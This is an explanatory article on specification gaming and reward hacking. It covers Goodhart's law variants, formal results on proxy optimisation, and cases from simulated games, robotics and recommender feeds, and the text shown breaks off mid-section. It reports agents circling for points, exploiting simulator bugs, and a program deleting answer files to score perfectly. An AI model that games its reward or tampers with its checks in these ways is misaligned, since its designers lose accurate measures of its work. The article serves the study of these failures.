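# Specification gaming in simulated games, robots and recommender systems

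## Goals, proxies and simulators

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what its designer wanted. The term is used in artificial intelligence research, where a program searches for whatever scores highest on a numerical objective that is often a stand-in for the real aim. For example, a boat-racing program can score points without finishing the race, and a news feed can collect clicks on articles that its readers regret opening. Much of what researchers know about the problem comes from simulations: video games, software models of robots, and recommender systems (programs that choose which items to show each person) tested on artificial users.

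Every case in this field has a goal, which is what the designer or user wants, and a proxy, which is the measurable quantity used in its place. It also has an optimiser, a procedure that searches for behaviour that raises the proxy. In a simulation, another program, the simulator, determines how the surroundings respond, such as where a robot's foot lands or whether an artificial reader clicks.

### How the optimiser and the simulator work

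The most common optimiser in this literature is reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. It adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. It learns only from these rewards, and nobody tells it what tidiness is.

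Evolutionary algorithms achieve a similar result by scoring a population of candidate designs with a "fitness function", copying the high scorers with random changes, and repeating. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of evolving a walking robot by scoring each candidate on how far it travels before it falls. Fitness serves the same purpose as reward, and either can be a poor proxy for the researcher's goal.

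Researchers use simulators partly because both methods need a great many trials, and simulated physics often runs much faster than real time. More importantly for this subject, a simulator lets researchers write down the goal as well as the proxy, hide the goal from the agent, and measure the gap between the two. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) did this in *AI Safety Gridworlds* with a set of worlds no larger than ten cells by ten. Each world has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which the agent never sees and which scores what the designers actually want. In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a target cell and loses a point per step, and a box stands in the way. R ignores the box, but R* subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner, because nobody can then push it back. With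 some tuning, two standard learning programs came to score well on R across these worlds, but they scored badly on R* wherever the two functions differed. Outside a simulator, researchers have no R* to consult, because it exists only implicitly in the behaviour that a designer hopes for.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

Agents often reach the goal too rarely to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carrying it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent playing at random essentially never wins, so it would receive no signal if it were rewarded only for winning. As Dharna and colleagues explain, researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also rises when the agent kills monsters and collects gold.

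Designers also use proxies because the real goal can take too long to measure. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an office-cleaning robot whose ideal objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. No one can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot's cameras also show only part of the office, and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by blocking its own view. Some goals, like a suitably polite tone of conversation, are hard to state in a form that a computer can check.

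A news feed has most of these problems at once. It records a click within a second, but whether the article benefited the reader may not become clear for weeks, if ever.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A feed can show three kinds of item. Each kind has a click rate and an average value, in arbitrary units, to the reader who clicks. Multiplying the two gives the average value of showing the item once.

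| Item | Click rate | Value per click | Value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 30% | −1 | −0.3 |
| News | 20% | +2 | +0.4 |
| Long read | 10% | +5 | +0.5 |

Suppose the feed begins by showing all three equally often. Each showing then gets 0.2 clicks and is worth +0.2 to the reader, on average. An optimiser that learns from clicks will shift towards clickbait until it shows nothing else. Clicks per showing then rise to 0.3, but the value to the reader falls to −0.3.

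The feed's click counter is accurate, and its optimiser has found the true maximum for clicks. Clicks are also some evidence of value, since a reader has to click on a long read to benefit from it. The damage depends partly on which items are available. With clickbait removed, the same optimiser settles on news, worth +0.4, which is only a fifth below the best available item. A designer who knew the value per click could reward value directly, but the feed records only clicks.

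In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. This is now known as Goodhart's law and is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with their cleaning robot. In an ordinary office, the amount of bleach used might track the amount of cleaning done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Goodhart's law describes a tendency without giving the conditions under which it occurs. Later work, such as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), set out to fill this gap with a formal definition.

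### What counts as specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This standard definition comes from *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020). When the objective is a reward, many researchers call the behaviour "reward hacking". Lehman and colleagues describe a clear case involving GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software. Its fitness function counts how many tests the repaired software passes. Given a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

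Other failures can look much like specification gaming to an observer, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to check the proxy. The proxy is high in specification gaming, whereas a mistake usually lowers it. For example, if a feed shows a story because its predicted click rate is 30%, but the actual rate is only 5%, the feed gets fewer clicks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a planning document from Google DeepMind, lists mistakes and misalignment as separate areas of risk, though it notes that real incidents can involve both.

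Poor training is a separate problem, in which the objective is right but the system has seen too little data or bad data, or is too simple to learn the task. More and better training helps in these cases, but it makes the click-maximising feed serve its readers worse. Amodei and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

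Goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal, is the hardest case to separate from specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game in which an agent earns reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

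*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it shares the world with an expert that does so, and it learns to follow the expert. When it is paired at test time with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, it follows that partner just as skilfully and collects repeated penalties, although it can observe them. The paper contrasts this with a test in which the agent's view is turned upside down. There the agent simply breaks down, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. This does less damage to its score, because an idle or random agent would usually score 0 or 1, while the skilful follower scores well below zero. Both failures differ from specification gaming because neither earns a high reward.

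Checking the proxy does not always settle whether a failure is specification gaming. Language models, programs trained to predict text, often produce false statements. One can call this gaming, because plausible falsehoods satisfy the training objective, or attribute it to the model's lack of ability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reports an interviewee's view that the choice between these explanations is a matter of judgement.

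Surprising solutions that designers welcome raise a similar difficulty. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move so odd that some players suspected an operator's error, and the move helped to win the game. AlphaGo had found an unexpected way to meet its objective, as GenProg did with its empty list. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the good from the bad. The distinction depends only on the designer's intention, which the specification failed to capture in full.

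### Flawed objectives and flawed environments

Specification gaming can result from a flaw in the objective or in the environment. When the objective is flawed, the agent uses the environment as intended, but the score rewards the wrong thing, as in the click example. The score may be sensible in a flawed environment, but the agent achieves it through a bug or a missing constraint. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases this way because designers fix a flawed objective by rewriting the reward and a flawed environment by patching the simulator.

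The boundary between faults in the reward and faults in the simulated world is fuzzy, as Dharna and colleagues admit. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area at first had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it indefinitely. The fault could lie in the reward, which did not penalise leaving, or in the world, which had no fence. The researchers changed both. In a combat task built on the game StarCraft II, agents learned to walk out of the zone in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in player then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed the zone. Dharna and colleagues note that the case would have gone into the other category if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, so the classification depends partly on which fix researchers choose.

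Sometimes the simulator and the objective are the same. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' model of the forces between atoms supplied the fitness score. The search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the search then broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

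Krakovna and colleagues avoid the sorting problem by counting the training environment as part of the specification. They treat a simulator bug as a false assumption that the designer never noticed making. Designers of real systems make such assumptions too, and those working on traffic routing, for example, might tacitly assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

An optimiser can also interfere with the measurement itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward tampering, as opposed to reward gaming, where the reward function itself rewards undesired behaviour. In one GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the comparison then gave perfect scores to it and every other candidate. In a recommender system, the user is part of the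 measurement process, and the system may be able to change the user's preferences.

### The collections and what they leave out

For a long time researchers shared stories of specification gaming by word of mouth, as jokes or as warnings. Amodei and colleagues put the subject on the research agenda in 2016 by naming reward hacking as one of five practical problems in AI safety. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several lists into one public list of 30 examples and invited additions. It had about 60 entries by 2020, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* counted more than 70 in 2023. Lehman and colleagues published their anecdotes from digital evolution in spring 2018. In 2026 Dharna and colleagues published a sequel that covers machine learning more widely, with 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, of work by over 100 researchers.

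None of these collections can show how often specification gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90, and printed 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The replies came from people who had a story to tell, and nobody counted the experiments in which the optimiser did roughly what its designer intended, so no rate can be calculated. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the intended and the actual selection criterion is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people, but this ranks kinds of surprise and does not measure the share of projects that go wrong. Dharna and colleagues go further and conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their 26 cases show that it occurs under very different optimisers and tasks, but a curated set cannot establish how common it is.

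The selection does not necessarily exaggerate the problem, though, because researchers who hit an exploit usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result. A boat driving in circles is also easy to spot and fun to retell, whereas a proxy that is slightly off may make a system less useful for years without anyone noticing. Amodei and colleagues warn that failures inside larger systems often go undetected. The collections probably contain too many spectacular cases and too few dull ones, and nobody knows how the two errors balance. Purpose-built tests do not show how common the problem is either. Leike and colleagues deliberately built the gap between R and R* into their gridworlds and expected ordinary learning programs to fail because of it.

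## Why optimising a proxy pulls it away from the goal

A gap between proxy and goal opens when an optimiser searches through many candidates using a measure that contains some error, even if the errors are random and average out to zero. Designers rarely create this gap on purpose, except in purpose-built tests. Theorists have asked how fast the gap widens and whether the goal keeps improving as it does. Their answers range from mild disappointment to unlimited harm, depending on what they assume about the errors.

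### Selecting the lucky

Suppose an engineer tests each robot in a batch of simulated walking robots once, on randomly generated ground. A robot's score (the proxy) is its true ability (the goal) plus an error due to luck with the terrain. Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The engineer keeps the robot with the highest score.

With 10 robots, the winner scores about 2.18 on average, and its true ability averages 1.09. With 1,000 robots, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. On average, half of the winning score is luck in both cases, because ability and luck vary equally. Searching more robots more than doubles both the winner's ability and the gap between its ability and its score. The engineer was right to search more widely, and would be wrong only to expect the winner to walk as well as it scored. If the engineer could have measured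 ability directly, the best of the 1,000 robots would have had an ability of about 3.24.

If luck (the proxy's error) varies more than ability (the goal), more of the winning score is luck. A candidate's expected ability is its proxy score multiplied by ability's share of the total variance. If luck has three times the variance of ability, on average a quarter of the score is ability.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead study the correlation between proxy and goal among the candidates that pass a cut-off. As the cut-off rises, this correlation falls towards zero, because the remaining scores are too close together to give much information about which candidate is better. With normal errors it falls extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because the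 goal keeps rising without limit even as the correlation falls. They also drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They prove that if the two are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal varies more than the error (a > b), the expected goal above a high cut-off m approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The ratio multiplying m is then always positive, so harder selection always helps.

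### Rare, enormous errors

Normally distributed errors are hardly ever very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary.

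Suppose a search selects the highest-scoring robot from a population whose average ability is 0. Each robot's score equals its true ability, except that 1 robot in 1,000 triggers a simulator bug that adds a random bonus, unrelated to ability, of anything from hundreds of points to millions. A small search will probably miss the bug, but a large one will almost certainly hit it. The robot with the biggest bonus then wins, although its ability is on average 0, the same as that of a robot picked at random.

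| Robots searched | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's ability, normal error | Winner's ability, rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The buggy score is a better proxy than the noisy one in a search of 100 robots, but it is useless in a search of 10,000. An engineer who had checked it on 100 robots would probably have thought it excellent.

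Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that error and goal are independent, that the goal has a finite average, and that the error has a heavy tail, substantially heavier than the goal's. As the cut-off on the proxy rises without limit, the expected goal value of the candidates that pass returns to the average for unselected candidates. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out a case between the two, with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error whose tail is exactly exponential. In this case, the expected goal value rises to a point and then stays level as selection gets stricter.

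Independence limits the loss in all these cases. A better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the cut-off as a worse one, so the selected group cannot be worse on average than a random draw. The group's average goal value can fall from its peak, as in the last column of the table, but not below its starting level.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how strictly one can safely select on a proxy when its errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of candidates can backfire. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their corresponding rule would allow selecting one candidate in about 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates is therefore weak evidence of how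 well a proxy will work under strong selection.

Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with training language models. Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting away from its original behaviour, measuring the drift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original behaviour, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty, just by producing vastly over-scored outputs slightly more often. An output scored at a million points adds one point to the average if it appears once in a million times, and a change that rare barely affects the penalty.

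To check whether real errors have such tails, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two openly available reward models, which are programs trained to predict human ratings. Most of the samples looked roughly normally distributed, although one test on 30,000 random strings was ambiguous. This is some reassurance about those two programs, but not about physics simulators, where a single bug may be worth any number of points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that recommender systems are at risk too, because a system that changes its own users creates feedback loops, which might cause heavy-tailed differences between performance in testing and in use.

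### Errors that depend on the goal

Even when errors are light-tailed, selecting harder on a proxy can stop improving the goal if the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normal with variance 1 and the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Candidates whose goal value lies between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and the proxy is exactly right for everyone else. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large positive error, because candidates good enough to reach that score without error are much rarer. The paper gives the expected goal value under extreme selection as 0. The correct value is 1, because candidates with goal values near 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score, but it is still true that beyond some level, harder selection brings no further gain. Kwa and colleagues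 think some kind of dependence also explains why earlier experiments measured a decline in the goal, which independent, light-tailed errors should not produce.

If the error depends on the goal, selecting on the proxy can also leave the goal lower than it began. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to go with the smallest values of the goal. As the cut-off on the proxy rises, the expected goal falls to 0, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above x shrinks with the square of x, doubling the cut-off cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and if it shrinks with the cube, to an eighth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal but its tail is thickest for the worst candidates. Selection then drives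 the expected goal towards minus infinity. Neither paper claims that real errors take these forms, but the examples show that checking the average and spread of the errors is not enough to rule out harm to the goal.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers optimisers whose strength depends on a single setting. It shows that if the true reward has upper and lower limits, and the optimiser meets some general conditions, then as the strength increases the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The paper calls this turning point the "hacking threshold". Under those conditions, a developer who sees the true reward rise and then start to fall has no reason to expect that stronger optimisation will raise it again.

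### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Random error is only one way a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, as with the engineer's lucky robots. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable because it affects any inexact measure. Their model uses normally distributed noise, and they expect a candidate with a very high proxy score to score high on the goal too, though not as high as the proxy suggests. A later theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that this expectation fails when the noise is heavy-tailed.

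In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may give low readings in winds stronger than it can tolerate. In Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulated test, a two-legged figure earns reward for running fast. Among ordinary gaits, a higher score had meant better running, but Skalse and colleagues mention an agent that discovered a cartwheeling gait so much faster than anything before it that it broke the simulator.

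*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the optimiser acts on something that correlates with the goal but does not bring it about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a proxy may learn to reward length. Picking the longest of several existing answers might still select an informative one, but a model that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without making them better. In the crudest form, the optimiser sets the measurement directly, as the GenProg candidate did when it deleted the files of correct answers.

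*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. Imagine a simulated feed that promotes sensational articles because they get the most clicks, and a publisher who wants to spread a political slant. Half of the publisher's articles are sensational and half carry the slant, independently of each other, so half of the articles that the feed promotes carry it. The publisher then withdraws every sensational article without the slant and every dull article with it. The feed still promotes sensational articles, but now all of them carry the slant. The publisher has made the feed select for the slant without altering the feed or faking clicks. This example is a concrete version of a small model in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, which also includes cases where the designer's own incentive creates the adversary, as when British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead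 cobras and people began to breed them. The 2022 reward-model paper did not examine adversarial effects because its models were too weak to produce them, and it warned that its findings might not hold for more capable models.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post on an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection to "regressional" has some merit. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses under pressure, but the regularity holds in the engineer's search with normal errors, where ability makes up half of the winning score whether the search covers ten robots or a thousand.

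### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail even if it measures everything it covers without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who values several attributes of the world but gives the optimiser a proxy that covers only some of them. The designer wants more of every attribute, but they all compete for limited resources. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy covers, and score higher.

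Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is utility, which is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on the screen. The designers use revenue and quality as the proxy, leaving out diversity because it is costly to measure and well-being because it is extremely hard to measure. In the paper, the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The figures below assume that these two start at 7 each, and revenue and quality at 1 each.

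| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains all lost | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimising the proxy also raises utility, from 16 to 20, because revenue and quality are scarce and gaining more of them is worth losing some diversity and well-being. Beyond that point, each further gain in the proxy lowers utility. The last step loses by far the most utility per unit of proxy gained, raising the proxy by 1%, from 14 to 14.14, and lowering utility by 1.86. If the feed had started at the balanced point, with 5 of everything, optimising the proxy would have lowered utility from the beginning.

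The damage in this example stops when the omitted attributes reach zero, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited damage. It assumes that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose that clicks and trust must add up to zero, and that utility is −e^(−clicks) − e^(−trust), so each further loss of clicks or trust lowers utility by more than the last. Utility is −2 when both are at 0, about −3.1 when clicks reach 1, and about −20 when they reach 3. It keeps falling without limit as clicks increase.

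The assumption of shared resources fits a news feed, where every item shown takes the place of another. It fits other settings less well, and the theorem does not apply if raising the proxy uses none of the resources that the other attributes need. The model also assumes that the optimiser pursues one fixed proxy to the end, whereas companies revise theirs.

Other small flaws in a proxy can do just as much harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that gives a little reward for an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards what the designer wants. In its three-state example, when the parameters are extreme enough, the policy that earns the most proxy reward goes to the instrumental goal and stays there.

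### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues ask whether improving the proxy could ever make the goal worse, without making assumptions about noise or resources. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected total reward under one function and lower it under the other. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards of a policy π under the two functions, the pair is hackable when the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

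They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

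Even the safe proxies become hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose every room is worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal. If it switches to cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always, the proxy falls to 0.4 while the goal rises to 1.4. Switching back raises the proxy but harms the owner.

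Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions by chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Small changes in the policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows, and unless the two rewards increase in the same directions, some shift raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains among nearly optimal policies, or among policies with a little randomness, because small shifts are still possible there.

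The conclusion reverses for a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, because small shifts are unavailable. Skalse and colleagues show that every goal then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs one more condition. For example, if the set contains only two policies and the goal ranks one above the other, any proxy must agree with that ranking, which makes it equivalent, reverse it, which makes it hackable, or rank the two equally, which makes it constant. The theorem holds if the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line. The paper calls the correction minor, and it would rarely matter in practice. A more serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and that proxy may be nothing like the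 one a designer would think of.

The 2026 paper also proves the impossibility result in a way that covers faulty simulators as well as faulty rewards. In the simulator case, the reward is correct, but the simulator and the real world respond differently to actions. If all stochastic policies are allowed, then even with an accurate simulator, some change of policy will improve results in the simulator and worsen them in the real world, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

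Accuracy does limit the size of the reversal, and the paper derives a "safe horizon" from it. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities, and let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate. No reversal exceeds ε on both sides if the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

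A simulator whose probabilities are off by at most 1% is safe for 11 steps if the tolerance is 1, the value of one perfect step. Making it a hundred times more accurate extends this to 101 steps, only about nine times as far. Long-horizon agents therefore need far more accurate simulators than myopic agents, which look only one step ahead.

### Why hackable does not mean hacked

If a pair of rewards is hackable, at least one change of policy is harmful, but an optimiser may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it ignores the size of the loss and counts policies that do badly on the proxy and well on the goal, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet the possibility is enough to make its reward hackable. They suggest weighting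 each pair of policies that the proxy and the goal rank in opposite orders by the chance that training would encounter it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a looser definition used by other researchers, in which hacking means doing worse on the goal than a reference policy.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a catastrophic proxy can exist at any level of misspecification, however slight. The proof constructs one that agrees with human values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst possible state. The paper calls this proxy unnatural and says that the theorem has no bearing on how often training would produce one.

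The result of optimising a proxy depends partly on where the optimiser starts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training and describes a harmful kind that need not involve hacking. Suppose a model initially gives a certain bad answer more often than the best one, and the proxy scores the bad answer above the model's current average but below the best answer. The best answer still scores highest, but training can draw the model towards the bad answer and leave it stalled there. The same scoring error would matter much less if the model almost never gave that answer to begin with.

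## Score and win rate in simulated games

Almost every video game keeps a score, which researchers can use as a ready-made proxy for success. Game designers create the scoring to guide human players, who already know that the point of a race is to win it. A learning agent has only the score to guide it. How far its behavior departs from the intended goal depends on both the game's layout and its scoring rule.

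### Points without progress

Most people understand the goal of the boat-racing game CoastRunners as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI added the game to an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that OpenAI's agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to reach them just as they reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20% above the human average, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

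An example with invented figures shows why the agent can score more by circling than by racing. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth one point each, and completing it takes two minutes and ends the race. A circuit of the lagoon takes eight seconds and earns 3 points, so the agent earns 45 points in two minutes of circling and can then continue. If the targets never reappeared, the agent could earn only 3 points in the lagoon and would do better to race. The same scoring rule therefore leads the agent to race on one map and circle on another, and a designer who read only the rule would see nothing wrong with it. Dharna and colleagues likewise doubt that the agent would have circled if the track had had no lagoon.

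OpenAI proposed several remedies but did not report testing any of them on the boat. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or a person could rate some of its runs. The agent could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, though OpenAI warned that this might go wrong too. An agent that had learned from racing games in which the penalty for leaving the road is small might treat it as trivial where the stakes are higher. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 post for DeepMind, describe the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps, and note that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward depends on the change in some measure of progress, such as distance along the course. A boat that circles back to where it started then gets no net reward, because it loses whatever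 it gained on the way.

NetHack agents usually train on the game's score because they almost never retrieve the amulet. Like the agent in the lagoon, they found a way to keep collecting points instead of advancing, though a slower one. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard research version of the game, reports that killing monsters and descending levels contribute most of the score in the early stages. New monsters keep appearing on the upper levels, where most are weak, while each descent makes an early death more likely. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a contest at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, many high-scoring agents stayed near the surface and killed monsters over and over.

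The winning agent had a median score of 5,300, which *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) describes as just above a beginner's. Winning the game requires a quest, about 50 dungeon levels and a set of special items. The paper calls the restriction of agents to the upper levels "intentional" and mentions agents that ended a game once they had passed a certain score, to save time. This suggests that the contestants did some of the gaming themselves, by writing such rules into their programs. The research version of the game offers other rewards that agents cannot earn by camping on the upper levels, such as 1,000 points for reaching the Oracle, a landmark between levels five and nine. These rewards are also proxies, since an agent that reaches the Oracle is still far from the amulet it needs to win.

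The clearest measurements come from the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) set up small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward function also rewards agents for damage and kills, with a bonus for victory. Units of the Protoss race have shields that slowly recharge. Agents learned to spare enemy Protoss units, wait for their shields to recharge and damage them again. The reward gives agents no reason to spare enemies that cannot recover.

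In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an algorithm called MA-Trace controlled three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are stronger at close quarters. Good play means shooting while the Zealots are far away and retreating as they approach. After a short period of training, the Stalkers won almost every battle. Later the average reward rose quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable, so an engineer who watched only the reward would have kept the worse team.

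The benchmark also has a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, which closes the shield loophole because it does not reward damage. However, a reward closer to the goal did not end gaming. According to Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers involved, the StarCraft agents that left the zone of control so that the game's built-in player would fight for them had trained without shaping rewards.

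Peter Whidden, a programmer, wanted an agent to explore the world of Pokémon Red, where tens of thousands of actions may pass before anything important happens. To encourage curiosity, his program stored shrunken copies of past screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen was not close to any of them. At first this worked, and the agent left the starting room and went outdoors. It then stopped in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their changing combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent got more reward from watching them than from walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

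Dharna and colleagues point out that this trap needed a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent that received only a list of nearby objects would have earned no novelty reward for watching the flowers, although it might have found some other endless source of novelty in the list.

### Winning by half a point

A program's win rate can differ from what a user wants, even though scoring a program on whether it wins seems to remove the gap between proxy and goal. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the full game as a research environment, calls the result of the match "the real reward that we care about" and says that the game's own score correlates with winning only to some extent. In Go, the difference between win rate and what a user wants arises in two ways.

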